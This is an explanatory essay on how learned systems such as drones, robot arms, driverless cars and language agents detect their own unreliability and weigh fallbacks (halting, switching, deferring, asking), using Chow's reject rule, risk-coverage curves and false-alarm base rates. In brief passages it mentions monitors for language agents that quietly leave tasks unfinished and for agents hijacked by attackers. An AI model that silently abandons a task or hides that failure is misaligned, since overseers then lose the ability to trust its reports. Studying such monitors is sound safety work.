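# What an AI agent should do once it recognizes it is out of its depth

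## Noticing unreliability and responding to it

A learned system is a program whose behavior comes from training on examples instead of hand-written rules. Robots, driverless cars and software agents based on language models all contain such programs, and all eventually encounter conditions that their training examples did not cover. Many can now estimate, while running, whether their output is reliable. Researchers have given less attention to what should happen when it isn't. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, a survey by Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2024), found that in most studies the system only raises a simple flag.

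Landing a delivery drone on a pad now covered in burning debris is a mistake, even if the drone has located the pad exactly and its flight controller can set it down there. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi et al., 2024) uses a case like this to show a kind of failure that ordinary checks miss.

The case raises two questions. The first is whether the drone is unreliable here, in the sense that its normal behavior would end badly. The second is what it should do if so. Knowing that the drone is unreliable doesn't settle what it should do. It could hover, fly on to a grassy field or call an operator, and the choice depends on its battery, what lies below and whether an operator is free, all of which are unrelated to debris.

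Some designs use a blunt rule to detect a problem. One of the prompts for *See&Say* (2026), a system that finds safe drop zones for package drones, requires the model to call the pad unsafe if it can see any object on it, whether a burning tire or an empty cardboard box. That rule may well be sensible, but it does not determine where the package goes next.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

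An input is out-of-distribution when it is unlike the data on which engineers trained the system or showed it to be reliable. This definition doesn't specify how different the input must be. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the problem with an image classifier that was right on 93.7% of the original test pictures. Its accuracy fell to 80.4% at a brightness factor of two, 55.2% at three and 37.9% at four, but these figures don't identify the point at which the pictures became out-of-distribution.

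They argue that the wrong output is the thing to look for, and that unfamiliarity is only a stand-in for it. They define the scope of a model as the set of inputs on which it is correct,

$$D_f = \{x : f(x) = \Omega(x)\},$$

where $f(x)$ is the model's answer and $\Omega(x)$ the true one. A perfect monitor would flag every input outside that set and no others. (A monitor is the component that estimates, during operation, whether the system's output can be trusted.) A monitor that looks for unfamiliar inputs instead will go wrong in both directions, since models get some strange inputs right and some ordinary ones wrong.

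For a robot, which acts over time, the definition needs a clock. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026), a paper on monitoring robots that turn camera images and instructions directly into movements, uses a standard form. The monitor computes a score $s(\tau_t)$ from everything the robot has observed and done up to time $t$, and the alarm comes at the first moment when the score passes a threshold $\delta$:

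$$T_\delta = \inf\{t \mid s(\tau_t) > \delta\}.$$

That event is the trigger, and what the system then does instead of its normal behavior is the fallback. A false alarm is a trigger on a run that would have gone well, and a missed alarm is a run that goes badly without a trigger. Timing also matters, because even a correct alarm is useless if it comes after the robot has dropped the glass.

Lowering the threshold leads to fewer missed alarms but more false ones. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) work on software that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. They call the share of dangerous images that the monitor lets through the "residual hazard" and the share of safe images that it rejects the "availability cost". The right balance between the two depends on how much harm a failure would do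 and how much would be lost by using the fallback.

### Doubt that more information would remove

*Things Machine Learning Models Know That They Don't Know* (Ruggieri and Pugnana, 2025) distinguishes epistemic uncertainty, which comes from a lack of knowledge, from aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in what is being predicted. More information can reduce only the first kind. A medical model has epistemic uncertainty about a patient younger than anyone in its training data, and data on younger patients would help. But if two groups of patients overlap on everything the model measures, another million records of the same kind won't remove the overlap.

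For a system that has to act, the practical distinction is whether it can get the missing information. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, point out that a driverless car may need to treat a blurred road sign differently from a sign it has never seen. Driving a little closer may clear up the blur, but a sharper picture won't help the car understand an unknown sign, so it needs somebody who knows what the sign means. Sometimes nobody has the missing information. No operator can tell a drone how hard the wind will gust in ten seconds, for example, so the drone can only leave a safety margin.

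### How a monitor arrives at its estimate

The easiest method uses the model's confidence. Most classifiers finish with a function called softmax, which turns their raw outputs into numbers that add up to one, and the monitor treats the largest of these as the probability that the answer is right. The system withholds its answer when this number is below a chosen threshold. The share of cases it handles by itself is called its coverage.

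Softmax can be a poor measure of confidence because it only rescales numbers. Ferreira and colleagues note that it was not designed to produce meaningful probabilities and is often overconfident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei et al., 2016), an early research agenda on accidents in machine learning, describes speech recognizers trained on clean recordings that did badly on noisy ones, often with high confidence. So the confidence estimate can fail in the conditions engineers added it to handle.

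A second method is to run several models on the same input and treat disagreement among them as a sign that their answers may be unreliable. This works only to the extent that the models are independent, since models with the same gap in their training can give the same wrong answer. It also multiplies the computation needed, which matters on a small aircraft.

The third method measures distance from past experience. Sinha and colleagues (2024) first record what the drone observes on flights that go well. A language model converts a description of each observation into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that descriptions with similar meanings get similar lists. In flight, the monitor compares the current embedding $e_t$ with all the stored ones $e_i$. In the simplest version the score is

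$$s(e_t) = -\max_i \frac{e_i \cdot e_t}{\|e_i\|\,\|e_t\|},$$

which is low when at least one past observation closely resembles the present one and rises as the nearest match gets worse. *Reliable Robotic Task Execution in the Face of Anomalies* (2025) applies much the same idea to camera images from a robot that reaches for a door handle.

The researchers use the same records to set the threshold. They score each stored observation against all the others and pick the value that, say, 95% of the scores do not exceed, so about one ordinary observation in twenty will set off the alarm. Their detector runs twenty times a second on a computer that a drone can carry. If successive observations were independent, that setting would produce roughly one false alarm per second of uneventful flight. They are not independent, so the alarms would come in clusters, but the drone could not respond to every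 one with a fallback that takes appreciable time or energy.

Monitors can also track behavior over time. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) presents Sentinel, a monitor with two parts. One checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent, and the other checks whether the robot is making progress on the task. A robot can fail either check while passing the other.

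No detection method is clearly best. Ferreira and colleagues describe conflicting results across the literature, including a benchmark in which several methods did poorly despite good results in the papers that introduced them. Each method also misses some kinds of problems. For example, one of the monitors that Dario and colleagues built checks the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach the system was designed for. It could not detect the artificial fog they added to the images, because the aircraft was still where it should have been.

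### When an anomaly matters

Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, argue that an unusual input, even when a monitor has correctly detected it, is not by itself a reason to fall back. In their view, a model's error matters only to the extent that it harms how well the whole system, from perception through planning to control, performs its task.

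Their example is again a delivery drone, one whose vision system fails to detect certain objects. Missing an unfamiliar breed of bird far away probably has no consequences, but the same error with a nearby tree may cause a crash. The drone's own state matters too. At high speed, one missed detection can make an obstacle impossible to avoid, whereas a slow drone may get a second chance to detect it. Ferreira and colleagues make the same point about cars. A car that mistakes a tree for a street lamp may drive exactly as it would have otherwise, unlike a car that fails to detect a pedestrian.

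The burning landing pad example shows the reverse, since every component can be accurate while the system as a whole is about to fail. A monitor that checks only the components would therefore trigger for the distant bird but not for the fire.

Someone or something has to judge the consequences of an object that the system, by assumption, does not know, which is difficult. Hodge and colleagues agree that an out-of-distribution input need not be unsafe. But they add that engineers gather evidence of safety for a stated set of operating conditions, and that outside those conditions the system may be safe but nobody can guarantee it. Sinha and colleagues (2022) similarly acknowledge that estimating a model's uncertainty is a first step, and that working out how that uncertainty affects the behavior of the whole machine is largely unsolved.

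The system-level view still seems the right standard for a monitor, but meeting it takes much more than detecting anomalies. One way is to split the work, as Sinha and colleagues (2024) do, between a fast detector that flags anything unusual and a slower language model that decides whether it is dangerous. Where no component can judge the danger, a rule as blunt as the one in *See&Say* is defensible, even though it will prevent some deliveries because of harmless objects such as cardboard boxes.

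### Four ways to respond

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* considered what an agent should do once it detects that it may be unreliable. It suggested asking people for information, though the agent may not know what to ask about a complicated task and may not have time to ask in an emergency. It pointed to cautious control policies for uncertain situations, which, as far as its authors knew, nobody had yet combined with methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs. It also suggested that an agent might gather information itself, for instance by moving closer to a speaker it cannot hear.

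For a program that only labels data, the question is fairly easy, because it can leave the label blank. A robot has no blank to leave. As Sinha and colleagues (2022) put it, a robot "must always choose an action", and doing nothing is one of the actions. Four responses cover most of what designers have tried:

- Halting: the system stops pursuing its task, as when a car pulls over, a drone lands or a software agent ends its run.
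- Switching: a backup controller, simpler than the learned one and trusted to keep the system safe, takes over.
- Deferring: the system passes the decision to a person, or to another system better placed to make it.
- Asking: the system puts a question to someone and then continues by itself with the answer.

Halting and asking are both forms of abstention, which means withholding an answer or an action. The agent can also continue more carefully, at lower speed or with wider margins, which is often enough when an anomaly turns out to be harmless.

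The best response depends largely on what still works. A drone gains little by switching to a backup controller that relies on the same unreliable camera input. This problem is common in practice. Ferreira and colleagues observe that, for machines that steer by vision, it is hard to design a simple controller that doesn't use machine learning. Deferring to a person requires a working connection and someone who is paying attention. Asking a question also requires the system to identify what it is unsure about well enough to ask about the right thing.

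Responses also differ in how long they take, and one that is too slow for the emergency doesn't help even if it would have produced the right decision. Ferreira and colleagues note that when vision fails, the usual choices are to return control to a human driver or to brake hard. Handing over control can be dangerous when the situation calls for a fast reaction. Braking is quick, but it may not be safe on a highway.

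Finally, some responses are easier to reverse than others. A drone that hovers near the burning pad while an operator looks at the picture uses only battery power, and can still go to the field afterwards. A forced landing may be irreversible, meaning that its effects can't practically be undone. Sinha and colleagues (2022) warn of a drone that responds to failing sensors by landing on a busy road. Ganai, Sinha and colleagues (2025) describe a similar risk in *Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning*. "Land in a parking lot" is reasonable advice for a drone that must avoid a fire truck, but not if there are people in the parking lot.

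## When falling back is worth its cost

Whether any of these responses is better than carrying on depends on how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, and what would be lost by falling back. The basic calculation comes from research on pattern recognition in the 1950s and 1960s.

### Chow's rule

Suppose that a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing and abstaining costs $d$. If the system's best answer has probability $p$ of being right, giving that answer has an expected cost of $1-p$. Abstaining costs $d$ either way. The system should therefore abstain when $1-p > d$, which is the same as

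$$p < 1-d.$$

This is Chow's rule, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (Chow, 1970). If the penalty for abstaining is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system should answer only when it is at least 90% sure. With two possible answers, the likelier one always has a probability of at least one half, so abstaining is never worthwhile if its penalty is more than half the penalty for an error. The threshold depends only on these penalties, so it stays the same for a more accurate model, though that model will reach it more often.

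Some errors are worse than others, so the general version of the rule uses expected loss instead of the chance of error. In *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers*, Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) have the system abstain when even its best answer has an expected loss greater than the loss assigned to abstaining.

An agent that acts needs one more change, because it usually has several fallbacks and their costs depend on its situation. Let $q(s)$ be the chance that normal operation goes wrong in the present state $s$, $C(s)$ the cost if it does, and $k_a(s)$ the expected cost of fallback $a$. The agent should carry on only if

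$$q(s)\,C(s) < \min_a k_a(s).$$

The cost $k_a(s)$ has to include the chance that the fallback itself goes wrong. Suppose a delivery drone's errors have a cost of 100, and asking its operator a question has a cost of 2, mostly in battery power while it hovers. The drone should ask whenever its chance of error is above 2%. But if the operator gives a wrong answer one time in a hundred, the expected cost of asking is 2 + 0.01 × 100 = 3, and the threshold rises to 3%.

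Now suppose the operator can't be reached, so the drone can only carry on or land on the spot. The table shows what it should do when its chance of error is 10%, which gives carrying on an expected loss of 10.

| Situation | Cheapest fallback | Fall back above | Best choice at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator available | Ask, cost 2 | 2% | Ask |
| No operator, empty field below | Land, cost 5 | 5% | Land |
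| No operator, a few people below | Land, cost 30 | 30% | Carry on |
| No operator, busy road below | Land, cost 100 | Never | Carry on |

The drone is equally unsure in every row. Only the price of its fallback has changed.

These penalties are harder to set than to use. Franc and colleagues point out that the penalties for making an error and for abstaining may be measured in different physical units. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, ask the reader to imagine choosing such penalties for disengaging an autopilot.

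Designers who can't assign a penalty to abstention can set a limit instead. They can cap the error rate on the cases the system handles and have it handle as many as the cap allows. Or they can set the share of cases it must handle and minimize the error rate on those. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) connects a cap on abstentions with settings limited by how fast someone can process the abstained cases. Franc and colleagues proved that setting limits and assigning penalties lead to the same strategy of ranking cases by expected loss and abstaining above some cutoff.

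So every cutoff implies how much worse an error is than abstaining. A team whose agent asks whenever the chance of error exceeds 2% is treating an error as 50 times as bad as a question, even if nobody on the team has compared the two. However, the proof assumes that abstaining is equally bad every time, which is false for the drone. With a single cutoff of 10%, it would land too readily over the road and too reluctantly over the field.

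### Coverage and the errors that remain

Let $g(x)$ be 1 when the system handles an input $x$ itself and 0 when it falls back. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, describe such a system with two numbers, its coverage $\phi$ and its risk $R$ on the cases it handles:

$$\phi = E[g(x)], \qquad R = \frac{E[\ell(f(x),y)\,g(x)]}{\phi}.$$

Here $f(x)$ is the system's answer, $y$ is the right answer, and $\ell$ is the loss from any difference between them. Moving the threshold changes both risk and coverage, and plotting one against the other gives the risk-coverage curve.

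Geifman and El-Yaniv brought this approach to deep neural networks. Their procedure picks a confidence threshold so that, with 99.9% probability, the error rate on the photographs the classifier answers stays below a chosen target. One of their classifiers sorted small photographs into ten categories and got about 6.5% of the photographs wrong when it answered every time. With a target of 5%, it answered 96.0% of test photographs and got 4.9% of those wrong. With a target of 1%, it answered 78.6% and got 0.9% of those wrong.

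With the stricter setting, the classifier refuses 174 more of every 1,000 pictures and avoids about 39 errors. It would have got the other 135 right. By Chow's reasoning, the stricter setting is worth using only if a refusal is less than about 23% as bad as an error.

A perfect monitor would rank every correct answer above every wrong one, so a classifier with accuracy $a$ could answer a share $a$ of all cases without mistakes and refuse only those it would get wrong. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far real classifiers fall below that ideal. They trace the shortfall to several causes, including cases that nobody could predict from the input, models too weak for the task and confidence scores that rank cases in the wrong order. Better scores can fix the ranking, but no score can remove the unpredictability.

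Demanding very low risk can make a system refuse too often to be useful. El-Yaniv and Wiener proved that, for classifiers that separate two classes with a straight boundary, there are data on which any method that guarantees zero errors must refuse every input. This is a worst case, and they also found favorable conditions in which a method can avoid all errors and still answer a useful share of inputs.

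Researchers often reduce the whole curve to the area under it. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026), on abstention in scientific reasoning, reports this area and also the risk at 80% and 90% coverage. The risk at a specific coverage is more useful to someone deploying a system. Franc and colleagues show that the area measures average performance when the coverage is picked at random, which is not how anyone deploys a system.

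### Strange inputs and tasks with many steps

Under Chow's rule a confident model always answers, which is a problem when the input is out-of-distribution. A classifier trained on cats and dogs may be sure that an airplane is a dog. Narasimhan, Menon and colleagues (2024), in *Plugin Estimators for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Detection*, derived the best rule for a stream that mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs. The system should abstain when

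$$(1-c_{in}-c_{out})\Big(1-\max_y P_{in}(y\mid x)\Big) + c_{out}\,\frac{P_{out}(x)}{P_{in}(x)} > c_{in},$$

where $c_{in}$ is the cost of refusing a familiar input and $c_{out}$ the cost of accepting an unfamiliar one. The first term on the left is ordinary doubt about the answer. The second grows as the input becomes more typical of the unfamiliar source than of the training data. If $c_{out}$ is zero, the formula turns back into Chow's rule. Otherwise the confidence a system needs varies from input to input, and it can be right to withhold an answer that the model rates as nearly certain. Narasimhan and colleagues also construct cases in which a fixed confidence threshold does arbitrarily badly.

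The difficult quantity is $P_{out}$, which describes inputs the system hasn't encountered. The researchers either substitute scores from existing detectors or estimate it from unlabeled data collected during operation. That data can help only with the kinds of unfamiliar input it already contains.

An agent also has to decide at every step, and its earlier actions affect the situations it faces later. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) extends abstention to this setting for agents that learn by copying an expert. The goal is an agent that rarely stops in its training environment and, in a changed environment, performs about as well as the expert until it stops. Both requirements are needed because an agent could meet the first by never stopping and the second by always stopping.

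Their method finds several policies that fit the expert's recorded actions, runs one of them and stops when another would act differently. For policies that act partly at random, it stops when the accumulated differences exceed a set limit. The researchers tested it in five simulated environments and had an expert take over after each stop. With a pendulum made 40% heavier, handing over closed 99.8% of the performance gap between the expert and an agent that never stopped. With a walking robot whose motors had only 40% of their usual torque, it closed 51%. Under the original conditions, the agents stopped in only 2.4% of pendulum episodes and 1.6% of walking-robot episodes.

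These results depend on an expert who can take over at any moment without penalty. The method also doesn't limit how often the agent stops in the new environment, and a large change can make it stop in nearly every episode. In one version of the game Space Invaders, a late handover did worse than no handover, because the expert took over when the position was already bad. Under the general rule, $k_a(s)$ had risen while the agent waited.

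### Why most alarms are false

Suppose one step in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor detects 95% of the dangerous steps and raises a false alarm on 1% of the safe ones. In a million steps, the monitor catches 95 of the 100 dangerous ones, but it also raises an alarm on 9,999 of the 999,900 safe ones. Only 95 of the 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

In general, if $\pi$ is the share of steps that are dangerous, $D$ the detection rate and $F$ the false alarm rate, then

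$$P(\text{danger}\mid\text{alarm}) = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Catching more of the dangerous steps would barely help. Even if the monitor caught all 100, only 0.99% of its alarms would be real. For half the alarms to be real, engineers would have to cut the false alarm rate to about one in 10,500 safe steps. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes the same argument about software that detects computer break-ins, and concludes that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor.

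The same arithmetic applies to language agents. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) built a monitor for agents that quietly leave a task unfinished. When it flagged 10% of good runs, a quarter of its alarms were real if 5% of runs failed, but only 6% if 1% failed. They recommend using it to rank runs for human review.

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) examines detectors of agents that an attacker has taken over. One detector scores an attacked run above a harmless one about 88% of the time, but if 2% of runs are under attack, it produces 12.2 false alerts for each true one. If 0.1% are under attack, only one alert in 250 is real. The detectors also flag difficult harmless runs more often than ordinary ones, so a published precision figure means little without a description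 of the harmless runs behind it.

An alarm that is usually false can still be worth acting on. In the example of the million steps, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 0.01% to 0.94%, and the absence of an alarm lowers it to about 0.0005%. The monitor can change the decision only if the threshold for falling back lies between 0.0005% and 0.94%, which happens when an error is between about 106 and 198,000 times as bad as falling back. If the ratio is lower, the system should carry on even after an alarm, and if it is higher, the system should fall back at every step, which means that it shouldn't be doing the task. The drone that can ask its operator has a ratio of 50, so it should keep flying when this monitor raises an alarm.

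An agent can wait for more evidence before it responds to an alarm. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes policies of this kind, because acting on every alarm is expensive and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. A second alarm, if it were independent of the first, would raise the chance of danger from 0.94% to 47%. But successive alarms from one monitor are far from independent, so a different kind of check helps more, such as the slower language model that Sinha and colleagues (2024) use to judge whether an anomaly is dangerous. Waiting for another alarm and running a different check both take time, which the system may not have.

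### Small alarm rates over long tasks

If a monitor raises a false alarm on each safe step with probability $f$, independently, then the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ steps is

$$1-(1-f)^n.$$

A false-alarm rate of 1% per step gives a 63% chance of interrupting a task of 100 steps and a 99% chance of interrupting one of 500. To keep the chance to 5% over 1,000 steps, the monitor could raise only one false alarm in about 19,500 steps. In practice alarms cluster, so fewer tasks are interrupted than the formula predicts, but longer tasks are still more likely to be interrupted. The risk of a dangerous step also grows with the length of the task. If one step in 10,000 is dangerous, a task of 1,000 steps has about a 10% chance of containing at least one, so a designer can't ignore the risk just because it is small at each step.

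For this reason, many researchers set the alarm rate for a whole run. Naagarajan and Streif score a run by its most unusual step and choose the threshold from the scores of successful runs. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) keeps adjusting a robot monitor's threshold after deployment, using only successful runs. In most of its simulated tests, the monitor raised an alarm on 8% to 9% of successful runs, close to the target rate.

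Updating the threshold only after successful runs was important. On one set of tasks, a version that updated it after every run cut false alarms to 0.5% but flagged only 29% of failing runs, against 94% for the restricted version. In tests with compound drift, where failures cluster, even the restricted version failed to control false alarms, raising them on 19% to 37% of successful runs.

### What frequent fallbacks cost

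A needless fallback withholds service the system could have provided. In *Fail-Controlled Classifiers*, Zoppi, Khokhar and colleagues therefore count withheld answers that would have been wrong separately from those that would have been right. A classifier's abstention rate alone doesn't distinguish the two, and a system that always abstains makes no errors but is useless. Fallbacks also cause delay, and those that rely on people can overload them.

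A lecture on *Intrusion Detection* from the University of Texas warns that frequent false alarms can lead people to disable a system or ignore it. A monitor that detects more dangers can therefore catch fewer of them in practice. If half the users switch off a monitor that detects 95% of dangers, it catches 47.5% overall, fewer than a monitor that detects 60% and stays on for everyone.

*RESCUE* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct measurements of how much alarms hinder a robot. The researchers tested two learned models that control simulated robot arms. They saved the simulation's full state at regular points, then returned to each point and either let the robot continue or ran a short scripted recovery in which it releases its grip and backs away. They also calculated the penalty for stopping and restarting the task, setting a reset at 1 and a typical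 successful run at 0.1.

From this they derived the highest false alarm rate at which stopping and resetting still pays:

$$f^* = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{d\,c\,(T_f-t_d)}{\Delta + C_{never}}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ is the share of failures that the monitor detects (unrelated to the $d$ in Chow's rule), and $c$ is the cost of one step. Stopping early saves $T_f - t_d$ steps. The denominator is the cost of throwing away a good run: the reset, adjusted for steps not taken, plus a fresh attempt.

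One robot model failed in 13.7% of runs. A monitor that watched for lack of progress caught 88% of these failures, on average at step 133 of 220, so each correct alarm saved an average of 87 steps, equivalent to about 0.09 resets. Each false alarm lost the equivalent of about 1.24 resets. To break even, the monitor could raise false alarms on only 1.0% of good runs, but it raised them on 7.25%. For a second model, the break-even rate was 0.45% and the actual rate was 7.04%. Even an ideal detector that spotted every failure at the start would break even at a false alarm rate of only 2.0% to 3.3%.

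Responding to the same alarms with the scripted recovery, a milder fallback than a reset, cut the extra cost by a factor of 3 to 13. Still, with either fallback, no real monitor showed a reliable advantage over never intervening on the two main sets of tests. With thresholds chosen to minimize cost, five of eight combinations of monitor and fallback raised no alarms. Stopping was worthwhile in some tests with deliberately weakened robots, including one where 34% of runs failed.

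These results are strong evidence against judging a monitor by its detection scores. They are weaker evidence against intervening, because nothing in the simulation could break and every failure was a robot running out of time. If each failure also did damage equivalent to one more reset, and an alarm came soon enough to prevent it, the first monitor's break-even rate would rise from 1% to about 11%. That is above its actual rate of 7.25%, so stopping would become the better policy.

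It therefore makes sense to choose a threshold to suit the fallback. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) gives two settings for a monitor of coding agents. The stricter one raised no false alarms but caught only 11.3% of failures, and the paper describes it as suitable for resetting an agent automatically. The looser one caught 85.2% of failures, with 86.4% of its alarms correct, and the paper suggests it for alerting a human operator. Readers should treat that high precision with some caution, since the paper reports a lift of only 1.02 for the monitor on these data, where 1 would mean no improvement on the baseline.

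### When many false alarms are acceptable

A monitor can be worth having even if nearly all its alarms are false, when an error would be catastrophic and the fallback is mild. For example, suppose a vehicle slows down briefly each time the monitor that raises 10,094 alarms in a million steps goes off. If each slowdown does 1 unit of harm and each accident does 10,000, the slowdowns do 10,094 units of harm in total and prevent 95 accidents that would have done 950,000. More than 99% of the alarms are false, but the monitor prevents about 94 times as much harm as it causes.

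Zoppi and colleagues note that a pedestrian or obstacle detector may do better to withhold an answer and trigger emergency braking than to miss somebody. They also point to railways, where a component that stays silent for several cycles already counts as faulty and the system moves to a safe state. In aerospace, they add, stopping is not an option, so the system has to handle a missing answer another way.

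The argument fails if the fallback does more harm than it appears to. If one slowdown in 100 led to an equally bad accident, because a driver behind failed to react, the 10,094 slowdowns would cause about 101 accidents while preventing 95. Much of the disagreement over cautious systems is about how much harm an unnecessary fallback does, which usually gets less study than the detection rate. False alarms seem easiest to justify when the response is brief, automatic and reversible.

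### Error estimates in unfamiliar conditions

The system has to estimate its chance of error, which the discussion so far has treated as known. Its estimates are often poor when inputs are unfamiliar. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule doesn't give the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class of input.

When errors are serious, overconfidence does more harm than underconfidence. Take again an error cost of 100 and a question cost of 2. An agent that estimates a 1% chance of error when the true chance is 10% will carry on at an expected cost of 10, which is 8 more than the cost of asking. An agent that estimates 10% when the true chance is 1% will ask at a cost of 2, which is only 1 more than the expected cost of carrying on.

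Overconfidence is also common on inputs unlike the training data, as with the speech recognizers on noisy recordings. Rabanser and Papernot tested classifiers on increasingly corrupted photographs, and on tissue images from a hospital that had supplied none of the training data. As the inputs moved further from the training data, the classifiers fell further below the ideal, and they no longer abstained specifically on the hard cases.

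Adjusting the confidence scale does not fix this. Most such adjustments keep cases in the same order, so a system with fixed coverage will refuse almost exactly the same ones as before. Rabanser and Papernot got better results by averaging several networks, which does change the order. Chow's rule also needs the probabilities themselves to be right, because it compares the chance of error with a real cost.

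Thresholds can also produce too many false alarms. *CURA* (2026), a monitor for agents that operate computers, raised false alarms three times as often when its designers applied it to runs by a different planning model. In robot experiments by Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues, one monitor set to a 5% false alarm rate reached 26.5% on tasks held back for testing. A guarantee like Geifman and El-Yaniv's does not apply here, because it assumes that new cases come from the same source as the ones used to set the threshold.

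Fresh data can correct the estimate, but only after the inputs have changed. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) aims to keep the error rate of a language model's decisions below a target through a series of input changes. A batch of labeled examples may arrive after each change, but until one does, decisions still depend on what the system learned earlier.

Without a trustworthy probability of error, a designer can still use the rule by calculating how likely an error would have to be for falling back to be the better choice. This threshold is the loss from falling back divided by the loss from the error, and it doesn't depend on the model's confidence. For the drone with an operator on call, the threshold is 2%, so an unfamiliar scene is reason enough to ask the operator. When the drone is above people and the fallback is to land, the threshold is 30%, so the drone would need specific evidence that its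 flight is going wrong, and unfamiliarity alone is a poor reason to land.

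## Halting, and when a stopped system is dangerous

A system halts when it gives up its task and stays in a state that needs no further decisions from it until someone restarts it. A car that parks on the shoulder with its hazard lights on has halted, but one that slows down and keeps driving hasn't, because it still has to make decisions. A drone that lands has halted whether it comes down in an empty field or on a busy road.

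There are three cases:

- Stopping at once: the system ceases to act wherever it happens to be, as when a car brakes to a standstill in its lane.
- Stopping after reaching a safe place: the system keeps operating long enough to get somewhere better, as when the car drives to the shoulder.
- Refusing to start: the system declines the task before beginning it, as when a drone stays on its pad in high wind.

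Refusing to start is usually the least disruptive way to halt, because nothing is yet in motion. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo driverless taxi came to a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. The company tightened its bad-weather restrictions the same day, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). Such restrictions can keep a car from beginning a trip it may be unable to finish. A car already at the water's edge should stop at once. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the defect was that on faster roads, the car might slow down for a flooded lane without stopping.

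The choice between stopping at once and going somewhere better first depends on two costs. One is the harm the system may do on its way to the stopping place, and the other is the harm that may follow while it stands there:

$$k_{halt} = M + hT.$$

Here $M$ is the expected harm of getting to the stopping place, $h$ is the expected harm per minute of staying there, and $T$ is the number of minutes until someone resolves the problem. Suppose a car stopped in its lane has a 1 in 10,000 chance per minute of causing a crash, and a car on the shoulder has a tenth of that. If a recovery crew takes 30 minutes, the risk is 0.3% in the lane and 0.03% on the shoulder. Driving to the shoulder is then worthwhile if the drive has less than a 0.27% chance of causing an equally bad crash. A car with working sensors could probably meet that condition, but one that is stopping because its sensors have failed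 may not.

### Systems with a safe state and systems without one

Engineers call a design fail-safe if a failure leaves the system in a state that is safe without further action. Train brakes are the standard example. Pressure in a pipe running the length of the train keeps the brakes off, so if the pipe breaks or the cars separate, the pressure falls and the brakes come on. No computer has to detect the problem, and signals hold back the trains behind.

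Even for a train, whether stopping is safe depends on the surroundings. In 1972 the crew of a burning express stopped it inside the Hokuriku Tunnel in Japan, as the rules then required, and 30 people died. The railway later changed its rules so that crews would drive a burning train out of a tunnel before stopping.

An aircraft in flight has no safe passive state in the short run, so its designers aim for a fail-operational system, one that keeps working after a failure at least until the aircraft is on the ground. Fail-operational automatic landing systems complete the landing automatically after a fault. Simpler ones disconnect without disturbing the flight path and leave the pilot to finish the landing or climb away.

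Before takeoff, pilots calculate a decision speed, known as V1, above which halting becomes dangerous. Up to V1, they can still brake and stop on the runway. Beyond it, the aircraft might run off the end, so they take off even with a failed engine and deal with the problem in the air.

Fail-operational designs usually rely on duplicate parts. If two flight computers each fail independently once in 10,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 100 million hours. But if 1% of failures affect both computers, both will fail about once in a million hours. Running two copies of the same learned model protects against broken hardware but offers almost no protection against out-of-distribution inputs, because both copies make the same mistakes.

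A car falls somewhere between the train and the aircraft. It can stop within seconds, but no signal holds back the traffic behind it.

### The minimal risk condition in automated driving

The usual reference for terms in automated driving is J3016, a recommended practice from the engineering society SAE International, which defines the term "minimal risk condition". The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019) restates the definition as a condition to which a person or the automated system may bring a vehicle, to reduce the risk of a crash, when it cannot or should not complete a trip. J3016 also sorts automated vehicles into levels. At level 3, a human driver must be ready to take over and bring the vehicle to that condition, while at levels 4 and 5 the automated system has to do it.

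The term "minimal risk condition" is misleading. Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that J3016 defines it as a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash, which need not be the stop with the least risk, and that the standard excludes safety from its scope.

The definition also doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, whereas a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward lidar (a laser rangefinder) might halt immediately. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), an international standard, classifies the maneuvers that lead to the stop. The two simplest are a straight stop, in which the vehicle only brakes, and an in-lane stop, in which it also steers to follow its lane.

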